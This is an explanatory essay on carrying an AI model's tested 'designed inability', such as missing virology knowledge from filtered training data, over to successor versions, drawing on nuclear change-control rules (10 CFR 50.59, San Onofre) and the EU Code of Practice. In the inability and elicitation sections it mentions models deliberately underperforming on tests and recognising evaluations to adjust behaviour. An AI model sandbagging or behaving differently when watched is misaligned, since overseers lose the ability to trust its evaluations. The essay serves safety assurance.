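# Carrying credit for a designed inability from one AI model version to the next

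## What it means to credit a model with an inability

An AI developer can build a model without a dangerous capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and then test the model to show that the capability is missing and hard to put back. The developer can rely on that result when arguing that the model is safe to release. But the developer will usually adjust the tested version, train it further or replace it before long. Someone, such as a safety lead, an outside auditor or a regulator, then has to decide whether the old result still counts for the new model or whether the developer must run every test again.

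The *predecessor* is the version that was tested. The *successor* is a later version that the developer derives from the predecessor or builds to replace it. A model has a *designed inability* when it lacks a specified dangerous capability because the developer deliberately built it that way. An *inability credit* is permission to rely on a demonstrated inability in a safety argument. The decision is whether a credit granted for the predecessor can pass to the successor.

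### Safety cases and inability arguments

The safety argument often takes the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed after accidents of their own (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development through to decommissioning (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so reopening it when the system changes is ordinary practice.

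That practice is harder to sustain for AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that the justification for a conventional system stays largely fixed until the next design change. Developers learn what an AI model can do only after training it, later adjustments change its risks, and a company that builds on another firm's model may receive an update without notice. One response is to specify in the safety case how much the model may change. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with two buffers, using illustrative figures: a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and additional training that uses over 10% of the computing spent on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Once the model has passed those buffers, the developer must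 prepare a new case.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) describes an inability argument as the claim that a system is incapable of some harmful act "even absent any safeguards". A control argument is the weaker claim that the system cannot do it with the existing safeguards in place.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to argue that a model is unable to cause a harm. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm. Because trying these strategies would be dangerous, the team designs harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies either. The developer trains the model on the proxy tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and checks that it still fails. The developer then has to defend the claims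 that this training would have brought out the ability if it were there, and that the red team is about as resourceful as real attackers. The developer also has to defend the claim that the model will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it, which a successor puts in doubt.

Training a model on the proxy tasks is a form of *elicitation*, the deliberate effort to draw out the most a model can do by prompting, tools or further training. Elicitation matters because inability is harder to show than ability, which a single success proves. A model may fail a task it can do because the testers prompted badly or, as Clymer and colleagues warn for more advanced systems, because it deliberately underperformed. They also rate arguments from inability as weak for very powerful systems, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capability.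 A developer who designs an inability tries to get round that limit by keeping the model strong in general and removing one capability.

### Inability and refusal

A model that will not help and a model that cannot help may look the same to a user. Two models sold by the AI company Anthropic show the difference. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

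Anthropic explained how such safeguards work in June 2026, when it launched the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. In the company's cyber evaluations, which involved no attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Yet Anthropic said that Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

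Fable's zero is therefore due to the classifiers. It can support a control argument, perhaps a good one, but not an inability credit, because anyone who runs the model without the classifiers has the capability immediately.

Refusal can also be built into the model, since developers commonly train a finished model to decline harmful requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, relays the argument that this training often acts as a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. Such wrappers are easy to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that existing methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile training. The successor of a model that merely refuses starts with the capability and may not keep the refusal.

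### Ways to design an inability

The most direct method is to filter the training data, removing text on the dangerous subject before pretraining begins. O'Brien and colleagues flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions a classifier then judged the flagged documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also tried blocking out single tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeping the rest of the document. No filter catches everything, and the share of unwanted text that a filter fails to remove is its *filter miss rate*.

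In unlearning, the developer pretrains the model on everything and then trains it further to try to erase the capability. This is far cheaper than pretraining a new model, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) points out that retraining on a few examples can rapidly bring the capability back.

A developer can also confine the dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model. During pretraining, text on the chosen subject changes only, or mainly, a reserved set of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), which the developer later sets to zero or switches off. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used this method to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Roland and colleagues built separate modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, so that trusted users could have a module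 that others lack. The inability belongs to the version without the module, so a successor built from the complete set of parameters starts with the capability.

The developer can instead train a narrow model, using only data for a single purpose. Habli and colleagues mention networks that identify pedestrians, and nothing in such training would teach a network to write malicious software. But narrow training gives no protection within the model's own field. Models trained on protein sequences can have dangerous uses in biology, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests data filtering on them for that reason.

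How firmly an inability holds depends on how much data and computing it takes to restore the missing capability by further training. Shilov and colleagues measured this for biology. A model that had gone through unlearning matched an ordinary model after training on 13 million tokens of biology text. Models with filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was, and the model with zeroed parameters needed 92 million. The models had only 254 million parameters, but larger experiments on filtered models suggest the same, and an unlearned inability looks like the weaker basis for a credit.

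A capability described as "hard to restore" is always hard to restore with a given amount of training. Roland and colleagues assumed an attacker with 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, and expect that an attacker with much more could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model. A developer training a successor may use far more data than that without any hostile intent.

### How a successor comes about

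Fine-tuning and continued training both start from the predecessor's parameters, so the successor begins with the same knowledge, abilities and gaps. Fine-tuning trains the finished model a little more on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to change its manner or fit it to a job. Continued training is closer to a second round of pretraining and uses large amounts of new text, which can add whole fields of knowledge.

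A successor retrained from scratch starts from random parameters. It shares only the training recipe with its predecessor, perhaps the same data sources and filter, and is often larger. In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up abilities that it would never have learned from the rest of its training data. Anthropic takes this seriously enough that Fable 5's classifiers also screen for attempts by outsiders to copy Claude's capabilities by distillation.

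A version number does not reveal which of these routes a developer took, so a reviewer has to ask.

### Why the cause of an inability matters

If all we know about the predecessor is that it failed the tests, we have a result for one set of parameters under one kind of elicitation, and the successor has different parameters. The tests may also be poor. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) identifies flaws in the tests used to check whether unlearning worked, and a survey of the field, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), holds that the result does not cover untested components. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks a Google DeepMind safety case, lists as an open objection that a model could recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour. It finds a strong case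 for dropping the inability part of the argument and relying on controls.

When an inability is designed, a reviewer knows its cause as well as the test result. The predecessor fails the virology tasks because its developer kept virology out of the training data, and the reviewer can check whether the same is true of the successor. If the developer fine-tuned the predecessor on customer-service transcripts, the reviewer can search the transcripts for virology. If the developer retrained from scratch, the reviewer can check that the same filter ran over the new data with the same settings. Such checks should cost much less than a full round of expert testing, and they do not depend on how the model behaves during testing. They are the main reason to think that credit based on design might carry over where credit based only on a score would not.

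Sometimes the check will show that the cause of the inability is no longer present. An engineer may have loosened the filter to recover performance on ordinary biology. Continued training may have added a large collection of journal articles, or the successor may have been distilled from a model trained on unfiltered data. These cases are easy to judge if the developer kept good records.

Crediting a new version with an old inability is harder when the cause of the inability is still there but may no longer be enough. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models learn more from each example, so the small amount of text a filter misses could be enough to teach a dangerous capability. Rathi and Radford recall a loosely similar case, in which GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from stray French phrases in English documents. But in their own measurements, filtering out medical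 text became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Roland and colleagues found a gap that kept widening up to 5 billion parameters.

Those results do not fully settle the worry, because they compare filtered models with unfiltered ones, while a credit depends on whether the successor stays below a fixed level of danger. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still improved on medical text as they grew, though more slowly. Medicine was also a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and both teams used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A big jump in size is therefore a reason to test again even when the filter has not changed.

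O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so a successor with identical training and a new search tool may be able to do what its predecessor could not. Some inabilities are also harder to design than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data give rise to capabilities, and filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Credit for missing virology knowledge is therefore probably better justified than credit for an inability to manipulate people.

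### The three possible decisions

The reviewer can carry the credit over as it stands, carry it over after a short test, or withdraw it and require a full retest. Each option requires a *baseline record* to compare the successor with. This document covers what the predecessor's reviewer credited, on what evidence and under what assumptions.

It makes sense to carry the credit over as is only if the change to the model cannot have affected the cause of the inability or any assumption in the baseline record. A light fine-tune of a model trained on filtered data might qualify if the reviewer can read all the fine-tuning examples. The same fine-tune is less likely to qualify if the inability comes from unlearning, because Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless training on unrelated tasks can bring unlearned knowledge back.

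When the cause of the inability appears intact but the change might have weakened it, the developer runs a *short test*, a smaller set of checks meant to show that the original demonstration still holds. If the successor passes, the credit carries over.

If the cause is missing, or nobody can establish whether it is there, the reviewer withdraws the credit. The developer must then run a *full retest*, which repeats on the successor every evaluation that supported the original credit. Nobody may rely on the inability until the new results are in, but withdrawal does not mean that the successor has been found dangerous. To release the model sooner, the developer has to justify the release on other grounds, such as the safeguards around the model.

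## How nuclear regulation sorts changes to a licensed plant

A nuclear plant runs for decades, and in that time pumps wear out, suppliers stop making parts and engineers find better ways to operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American plants, does not want to approve every new valve, but it does want to review a redesigned cooling system before anyone relies on it. Since 1962, a rule called 10 CFR 50.59 has let operators make some changes on their own authority and required them to obtain a *license amendment* for others, which is a change to the plant's license that the NRC must approve before the operator changes the plant.

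An operator submits a final safety analysis report to obtain its license. The report describes the plant's equipment and procedures and gives the calculations showing how the plant would withstand a list of accidents and equipment failures. It is the nuclear counterpart of the baseline record because the NRC relied on it to license the plant and the operator compares later changes with it.

According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a handbook from the industry's trade association, the operator's engineers must satisfy themselves that a change is safe before they use 50.59 to find out whether the NRC has to review it. Even a safe change may need an amendment. Before 1999, the rule's term for a change that needed review was an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC explained in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that accompanied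 the revised rule, that it was dropping the phrase because people confused the need for review with a finding about safety.

### From a proposed change to a decision

The current text of 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR (the online edition of U.S. federal regulations), covers changes to equipment and procedures, as well as tests or experiments that the safety analysis report does not describe. An operator first checks whether a more specific regulation governs the activity. Changes to emergency plans, for example, fall under their own rules instead of 50.59.

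The operator next screens the activity, which counts as a change only if it affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how the operator performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will do its job. The NRC gave the example of new bearings for a pump. Even if the safety analysis report describes the pump and the flow it must deliver but doesn't mention bearings, the operator has to check whether the new bearings could affect the flow. If they could, the replacement is a change. New job titles and taking a component out of service for maintenance don't count as changes. However, the NRC warned that leaving a component out of service for long enough has the same effect as removing it.

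Operators must screen and evaluate even the changes that the NRC demands. Suppose the NRC orders plants to prepare for a complete loss of electrical power, and an operator responds by connecting a new diesel generator to the circuits that feed the safety equipment. The connection might make those circuits more likely to fail, and the NRC did not consider that connection when it wrote the order.

The operator then checks the technical specifications, which are limits and conditions in the license itself. If the change requires different specifications, the operator needs a license amendment, however small the effect. Otherwise, the operator evaluates the change against eight criteria and needs an amendment if it meets any of them.

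Large projects take years, so operators asked whether they could begin work while the NRC was still reviewing them. The agency agreed they could install and test new equipment before the review ended, provided the installation and testing did not themselves need approval. An operator that does so risks the NRC refusing to let it use the equipment.

### The eight criteria

An operator must obtain an amendment before making a change that would:

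1. make an accident in the safety analysis report more frequent, by more than a minimal amount;
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment in the report more likely, by more than a minimal amount;
3. increase the radiation dose from an accident in the report by more than a minimal amount;
4. increase the radiation dose from an equipment malfunction in the report by more than a minimal amount;
5. make possible an accident of a type that the report does not cover;
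6. make possible a malfunction of safety equipment with a result that the report does not cover;
7. take a barrier against the release of radioactive material past its design limit, or alter the limit;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to establish the plant's design or to analyse its safety.

The regulation uses the word "consequences" where this list refers to radiation dose. The NRC confirmed that "consequences" means dose, including the dose to workers in the control room.

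There is no minimal allowance for new types of accident, but the NRC does not count a new cause of a known accident as a new type. The new cause may still make the accident more frequent. A new type of accident must also be credible under the original analysis's assumptions, such as a single random failure. The criterion does not apply to accidents that would require several unrelated failures at once.

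The NRC's criterion for malfunctions concerns their results, not their causes. An operator might replace a motor-driven valve with one driven by compressed air, which can fail in ways the old one could not. If the safety analysis already covers what happens when the valve fails, the replacement does not trigger the criterion.

The barriers at an operating reactor are the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water, and the containment building. Each has numerical limits, such as a pressure limit, set far enough from the point of failure to give confidence in the barrier. The operator needs NRC approval for any change that would cause a limit to be exceeded, even slightly. Altering a limit also requires approval, even to make it stricter, because the NRC regards that as a fundamental change to the design.

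Operators have considerable freedom within the limits. The NRC described a plant whose safety analysis report states that its backup feedwater pumps deliver 700 gallons of water a minute. New tests show that they can deliver only 500. The operator repeats the safety analysis by the same method and finds that 500 gallons is enough for every necessary function, without challenging any barrier's limit. It may then keep the pumps and correct the report without a license amendment. The pumps have lost over a quarter of their stated flow, but the NRC decided that it did not need to review every loss of spare margin.

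### Written evaluations and reports

An operator that makes a change without a license amendment must explain in a written evaluation why none was needed. Under the eCFR, operators must keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for five years. At least every 24 months, they must send the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarizes its evaluation. Operators of some new plants must report at least every six months until the NRC has made the findings that allow the plant to start operating.

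The NRC therefore learns of many changes after the operator has made them, and depends on inspectors to catch mistakes. Inspectors need written records to do this. In 1999 the NRC clarified that operators must keep these records for changes they evaluate against the criteria, but not for activities they screen out beforehand, so mistakes in screening are the hardest for an outsider to find.

### Why the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999

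Under the old text, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", or if the change reduced a "margin of safety". Almost any change may increase the probability of some accident, and the NRC conceded that a strict reading had placed a significant burden on the industry with no clear benefit to safety. Nobody had defined "margin of safety" either, and people had disagreed for years about what it meant.

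The industry and the NRC lived with these ambiguities for three decades, until their differences became acute in 1996. The Nuclear Energy Institute complained that operators were preparing amendment requests for changes with little or no effect on the plant. Some operators had abandoned improvements after discovering that they would need an amendment, so in those cases the rule worked against safety. The Institute is an interested party, but the NRC accepted much of its case. The agency published a draft in October 1998 and received comments from 60 organisations and individuals, 40 of whom endorsed the Institute's position.

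The final rule replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". Under the rule, operators also no longer have to prove that a change could not create a new type of accident. They need an amendment only if they can reasonably conclude that it would.

The margin of safety was harder to replace. The NRC considered controlling every input to the safety calculations, but that would have given each number in the safety analysis report the force of a license condition. It also considered dropping margin, as many commenters wanted, but decided that the remaining criteria might not be enough. Instead, it protected margin indirectly. The criterion on barriers preserves the distance between a limit and failure, and the criterion on methods preserves the caution built into the calculations.

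The NRC's argument for tolerating minimal increases rests on how it originally licensed the plants. Its reviewers had sorted accidents into broad frequency classes, such as those likely to happen once in a plant's life and those not expected at all. They had generally assumed that equipment would fail, without estimating how often, and had set cautious radiation limits. A very small shift in frequency or dose could not overturn conclusions reached so coarsely. This argument is persuasive for one small change but less so for a long series of them.

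### What counts as "more than minimal"

The operator judges changes in the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions qualitatively. The NRC accepted existing industry guidance that counts an effect as no increase if it is too small or too uncertain to establish a clear upward trend. If a change moves an accident into a more frequent class, the increase in frequency is more than minimal. The classes are so wide that an increase can also be more than minimal when the accident stays within its class.

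A change does not raise the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally if the equipment still meets its design assumptions, for example about earthquakes and high winds. The operator needs approval if the change would put more stress on a pipe than the engineering code allows, or if it would undo a commitment to keep duplicate systems or to separate them from each other.

Commenters asked for numbers, and some suggested taking them from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers model combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how often each would happen. The NRC declined because it had built 50.59 around a fixed set of accidents, while risk assessments also include more severe ones, and it thought combining the two would require a more fundamental rewrite of the rule.

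Radiation doses are easier to quantify, because operators already calculate them. The NRC allows an increase of up to one tenth of the margin that remains between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit:

new dose − current dose ≤ 0.1 × (limit − current dose)

For some accidents, the NRC's review manual also gives a guideline dose below the limit, which the new dose must not exceed. The NRC worked through several cases, with doses in rem, a unit of radiation.

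| Accident | Current dose | New dose | Limit | Largest increase allowed | Amendment needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling accident | 50 | 70 | 300 | 25 | No |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 25 | 29 | 300 | 27.5 | No |
| Fuel handling accident | 25 | 65 | 300 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant (control room dose) | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

In both fuel handling accidents, the dose after the change is below the 75 rem guideline. The change that brings the dose to 65 rem needs an amendment and the one that brings it to 70 rem does not, because the test is based on how much the dose increases. The control room dose also stays within its limit, but the change would use up half of the remaining margin.

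The NRC treats differences of about 0.1 rem as calculation error, so a plant already above the guideline, at 77 rem, could go to 77.1 rem without approval, but not to 77.2.

Some commenters wanted a threshold of 20 percent of the remaining margin, and others wanted no review until a dose reached the limit. The NRC replied that if doses could rise to the limit without review, it could not check the operator's work beforehand.

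### How small increases add up

Under paragraph (c)(3) of the rule, the operator compares a change with the current safety analysis report, including the effects of changes made since the last formal update. The NRC says changes must be judged against "the existing facility, not the facility as originally described". This makes sense for any single evaluation, because an operator that has replaced a cooling pump would learn little by comparing the next change with a plant that still had the old one.

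But it also means that every accepted increase becomes the starting point for the next. Take an accident with a calculated dose of 25 rem, a limit of 300 and no lower guideline. The margin is 275 rem, so the operator may make a change that raises the dose by a tenth of that, 27.5 rem, to 52.5. The margin is then 247.5 rem, and another change may add 24.75. If each change is the largest permitted, the margin after *n* changes is 275 × 0.9ⁿ rem. After seven changes the dose is about 168 rem and more than half of the original margin has gone. Making the same total increase in a single change would have exceeded the original 27.5 rem threshold by a factor of about five.

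Each permitted increase in dose is smaller than the last, so the dose never reaches the limit, and where the NRC has set a guideline, the increases stop earlier. However, a series of permitted increases can still take the plant far from the one the NRC licensed. Operators judge changes in accident frequencies and malfunctions in words rather than numbers, so those changes cannot be added up.

The NRC's 1998 draft rule would have required operators to describe how each change affected the probability and consequences of accidents, so that its staff could follow the cumulative effect. Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary when each increase was minimal. They also objected to having to quantify judgements they had made without numbers. The NRC agreed that the burden was not justified and dropped the requirement. That left the reports that operators send at least every 24 months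 and the updates to the safety analysis report, which must reflect the effects of all changes. A diligent reviewer could use successive updates to reconstruct the rise in a calculated dose, but would struggle to do the same for the likelihood of a malfunction.

The moving baseline can also penalise improvements. Commenters pointed out that an operator who reduces a dose may then need approval for an increase that would have been acceptable without the reduction. An operator might try to avoid this by evaluating several changes together, but the NRC was wary of this because a benefit in one place could hide a harm in another. It accepted many of the industry's ideas about evaluating interdependent changes jointly and left the details to later guidance.

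All of this assumes a baseline good enough to compare changes against. One company asked for the same flexibility at plants that enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. The NRC refused because much less information was available about those plants' design basis, meaning what each part had to do and within what limits. It concluded that change control can succeed only if the operator knows the design basis of what it is changing. That is a reason to ask how complete a model's baseline record is before asking how much the model has changed.

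### Changing the method of calculation

Without a rule on methods, an operator could get round the other criteria by adopting a less conservative method of calculation, updating the safety analysis report, and later arguing that a physical change was acceptable because the plant still met its limits under the new method. The NRC therefore treats the methods in the report as part of the plant. Without seeking new approval, an operator may modify a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or switch to a different method if the NRC has already approved it for the intended application.

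Here, a result is "conservative" if it comes out closer to the limit. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance illustrates this with a containment building whose pressure after an accident must stay below 50 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The existing method predicts a peak of 45 psig.

If a revised method predicts 48, the operator may adopt it without approval. The apparent margin shrinks, leaving the operator less room for later changes. If the revised method predicts 40, the operator needs approval. The containment has not improved, but the apparent margin has doubled from 5 to 10, and the operator could use up the extra 5 on real changes to the plant. The lower figure may well be more accurate, and the NRC may well approve the method, but it wants to examine the method before anyone relies on it.

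A new result can be somewhat further from the limit and still count as "essentially the same" if the difference is within the analysis's ordinary margin of error and does not decide whether the plant meets a requirement.

Operators also may not pick only the convenient parts of an approved method. In one NRC example, an earthquake analysis assumes 0.5 percent damping of pipe vibration. Assuming 2 percent would lower the calculated stresses, but the operator may not simply substitute that figure. It may use 2 percent if the NRC has approved another method that includes this figure and the operator adopts all of that method's other assumptions.

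The NRC also separates methods from inputs. An operator that installs a different measuring instrument may use the new instrument's uncertainty in the calculation, because that uncertainty is a property of the equipment. If the operator stops allowing for uncertainty and assumes that the instrument always reads correctly, it has changed the method.

In a 1997 paper written while they were preparing the new rule, NRC staff found that an operator could not judge a change by comparing the results of two different methods, according to the NRC's 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The operator had to choose one valid method and apply it to the plant both before and after the change. Otherwise nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the plant and how much from the calculation. An AI developer has the same difficulty when it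 tests a successor model with better elicitation than it used on the predecessor.

### San Onofre

How well the process works depends on the operator noticing what it has changed. Southern California Edison missed a good deal of what it changed at its San Onofre plant. It replaced the plant's steam generators in 2010 and 2011 without first obtaining a license amendment for the replacement. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. The tube walls are part of the barrier that keeps radioactive material in. One of the new generators leaked in January 2012, and Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013.

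Public interest groups and members of Congress questioned why Edison had been able to replace the generators under 50.59. The NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, took up their concerns in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). It sought to learn from NRC officials whether the replacement had required an amendment and whether a review would have revealed the problems with the generators. The NRC had noted in 1999 that the amendment process also lets members of the public take part, while for other changes they can only read the summaries afterwards.

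NRC inspectors found that Edison had misapplied the rule when it changed computer programs, according to a notice the NRC (2016) sent to all plant operators. Edison had calculated the stresses on the original steam generators with a program called ANSYS and used another, ABAQUS, for the replacements. It classified this as an adjustment to one element of its method, for which it needed only to show that the results were conservative or essentially the same. The inspectors decided in 2012 that Edison had switched to a different method, so it should have established that the NRC had approved ABAQUS for this particular use.

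When challenged, Edison cited examples of approval, including three research reports that contractors had written for the NRC. The reports did not count because approval takes the form of either a safety evaluation that accepts a method for a whole class of plants or an amendment for an individual plant. The NRC recorded a minor violation because Edison's written evaluation did not adequately support its conclusion that the change needed no amendment.

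The notice also reports that, in replacing the generators, Edison changed at least 14 other methods of evaluation in one section of its safety analysis report and failed to identify them as changes that it had to evaluate. The NRC took no enforcement action over this failure, because the issue came up only after Edison had decided to close the plant.

Operators may overlook such changes because a "method" can be very simple. The NRC reminded them that adding two numbers could count as a method, and that replacing a computer calculation with a hand calculation may also need an evaluation.

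The NRC left the rule unchanged. Its notice restated the existing interpretation and required nothing new of operators, so in the NRC's view the fault lay in how Edison had carried out the procedure. The evidence partly supports that view. The violations concern calculations and records, and they do not establish that NRC reviewers would have foreseen the leak. The critics can fairly answer that when the operator decides what the regulator sees, the rule depends on the operator's list of changes. Edison put the change of computer program in the wrong category, but inspectors could dispute that decision because Edison had written an evaluation of it. They had no such evaluation to read for the 14 other methods.

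### The 2026 proposal

In the summer of 2026, the NRC proposed relaxing the rule in two ways. The proposal was part of a 553-page package that followed President Trump's May 2025 order for a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought the package might be the agency's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation.

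Operators could use probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change makes an accident or malfunction no more than minimally more likely. The NRC rejected this approach in 1999, but now argues that risk assessment has matured and that the agency already relies on it for other purposes, such as maintenance and fire protection. The operator would calculate how much the change adds to the yearly frequency of accidents that damage the reactor core and of accidents that cause a large, early release of radioactive material. The operator would need a risk model that covers the change in full and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and the plant's successive layers of protection. The other six criteria would stay in place, and operators could still assess likelihood qualitatively instead.

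Expressing these judgements as numbers would make them easier to check and, at least in principle, to add up over time. The numbers would also be uncertain, since a very small change in calculated risk is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

The other relaxation concerns methods of calculation. An operator could set up a programme to verify and validate its computer models and measure their uncertainty. If the NRC approved the programme for a particular method, the operator could change that method without further approval, as long as the new version met the programme's standards. The NRC would review how the operator decides to trust a model instead of reviewing each model.

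The NRC reasons that computing has advanced enormously since operators wrote their original safety analyses. Operators must currently go through the amendment process to use a more realistic method, which discourages improvement. Designers of new types of reactor would benefit most, because they often have few experimental data when they apply for a license and could refine their methods as the reactor runs. However, the NRC would not accept one general-purpose programme for everything, because the physics and uncertainties vary too much. Each method would need a validation process that the NRC had approved for that use.

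This would deal with the problem of good methods waiting in a queue. It would do less about what went wrong at San Onofre. Edison did not recognise 14 changes of method there as changes, and a validation programme can only test the changes submitted to it.

The proposal was not yet final in late October 2026. On 22 October the NRC announced a different rule, which it described as the first major change to its reactor regulations finalised under the president's order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). That rule lets a company applying to build a commercial reactor carry over evidence from tests of demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The company must identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and still show that the commercial reactor meets the NRC's requirements.

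## What AI rules already require when a model changes

The closest AI counterpart to 10 CFR 50.59 is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The Code lets a developer apply lighter requirements to a new model if it closely resembles one that has already passed a full assessment. Following the Code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which puts legal duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models because of their "systemic risk", the risk that their capabilities cause harm on a very large scale.

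The European Commission describes the Code on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. It was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on changed models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues caution in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following that chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

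### Safe reference models

A developer that has signed the Code carries out a full assessment before putting a model on the EU market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The assessment must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. The developer then gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

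The developer does not have to repeat parts of a model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This could include an old result showing that the model lacks an ability, but the chapter gives no method for deciding when a result is still appropriate. Its rules for comparing models are more exact. They let a developer qualify for lighter duties by comparing a later model with one already assessed, called a *safe reference model*.

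A model can be a safe reference for a particular risk if it has been through the full assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Two of these conditions are weaker than they look. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can be a reference without having gone through the full assessment, so its baseline record may be thin. The NRC refused flexible change rules to uranium enrichment plants because of the same problem. The chapter also assumes that a developer has enough insight into all of its own models, even if it kept poor records of the training data.

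"Safe" here means that the risk is acceptable, which may be true only because of the safeguards around the model. A model like Fable, which has the capability but restricts access to it with classifiers, could qualify. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a model's reference status that anyone has credited it with an inability.

### The three tests for a successor

A developer may treat a successor as a "similarly safe or safer model" for a given risk if it passes three tests:

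1. **Scenarios.** After identifying the successor's risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about than with the reference model.
2. **Benchmarks.** On relevant light-weight benchmarks, the successor scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
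3. **Differences.** The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially. It also has no other good reason to think that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

Judging each risk separately works well for a designed inability. A successor that is much better at programming will probably fail the benchmark test for cyberattacks, but it may still pass the one for biological weapons if its developer kept virology out of both models' training data.

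The benchmark test could miss a weakened inability, because two models may get equally low scores on virology questions even though one needs far less training to learn the subject. The chapter offers some protection because it requires the developer to run these benchmarks under the same rules as its main evaluations. Those rules call for elicitation at least as strong as a realistic attacker's, and they list fine-tuning as one method. Fine-tuning both models on the same biology text before testing them would give the developer some information about how much training each needs to relearn the subject, which trying different prompts alone would not.

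A reviewer can use the differences test to ask about the cause of the inability. Samwald and colleagues list filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, so a looser filter is a difference that the developer has to consider. So is a new search tool, because it changes what the model can access. But the test covers only *known* differences. Edison failed to recognise 14 changes of method at San Onofre, and an AI developer with poor records could pass the test by similarly missing changes.

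The chapter has no rule specific to designed inability, so a developer whose model lacks a capability follows the same procedure as one whose model merely refuses to use it. The chapter's example of data filtering concerns undesirable tendencies, such as giving an unfaithful account of the model's own reasoning. The introduction comes closer to the subject when it encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities.

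### Which duties fall away

| Duty | What the developer normally does | When the duty falls away |
|---|---|---|
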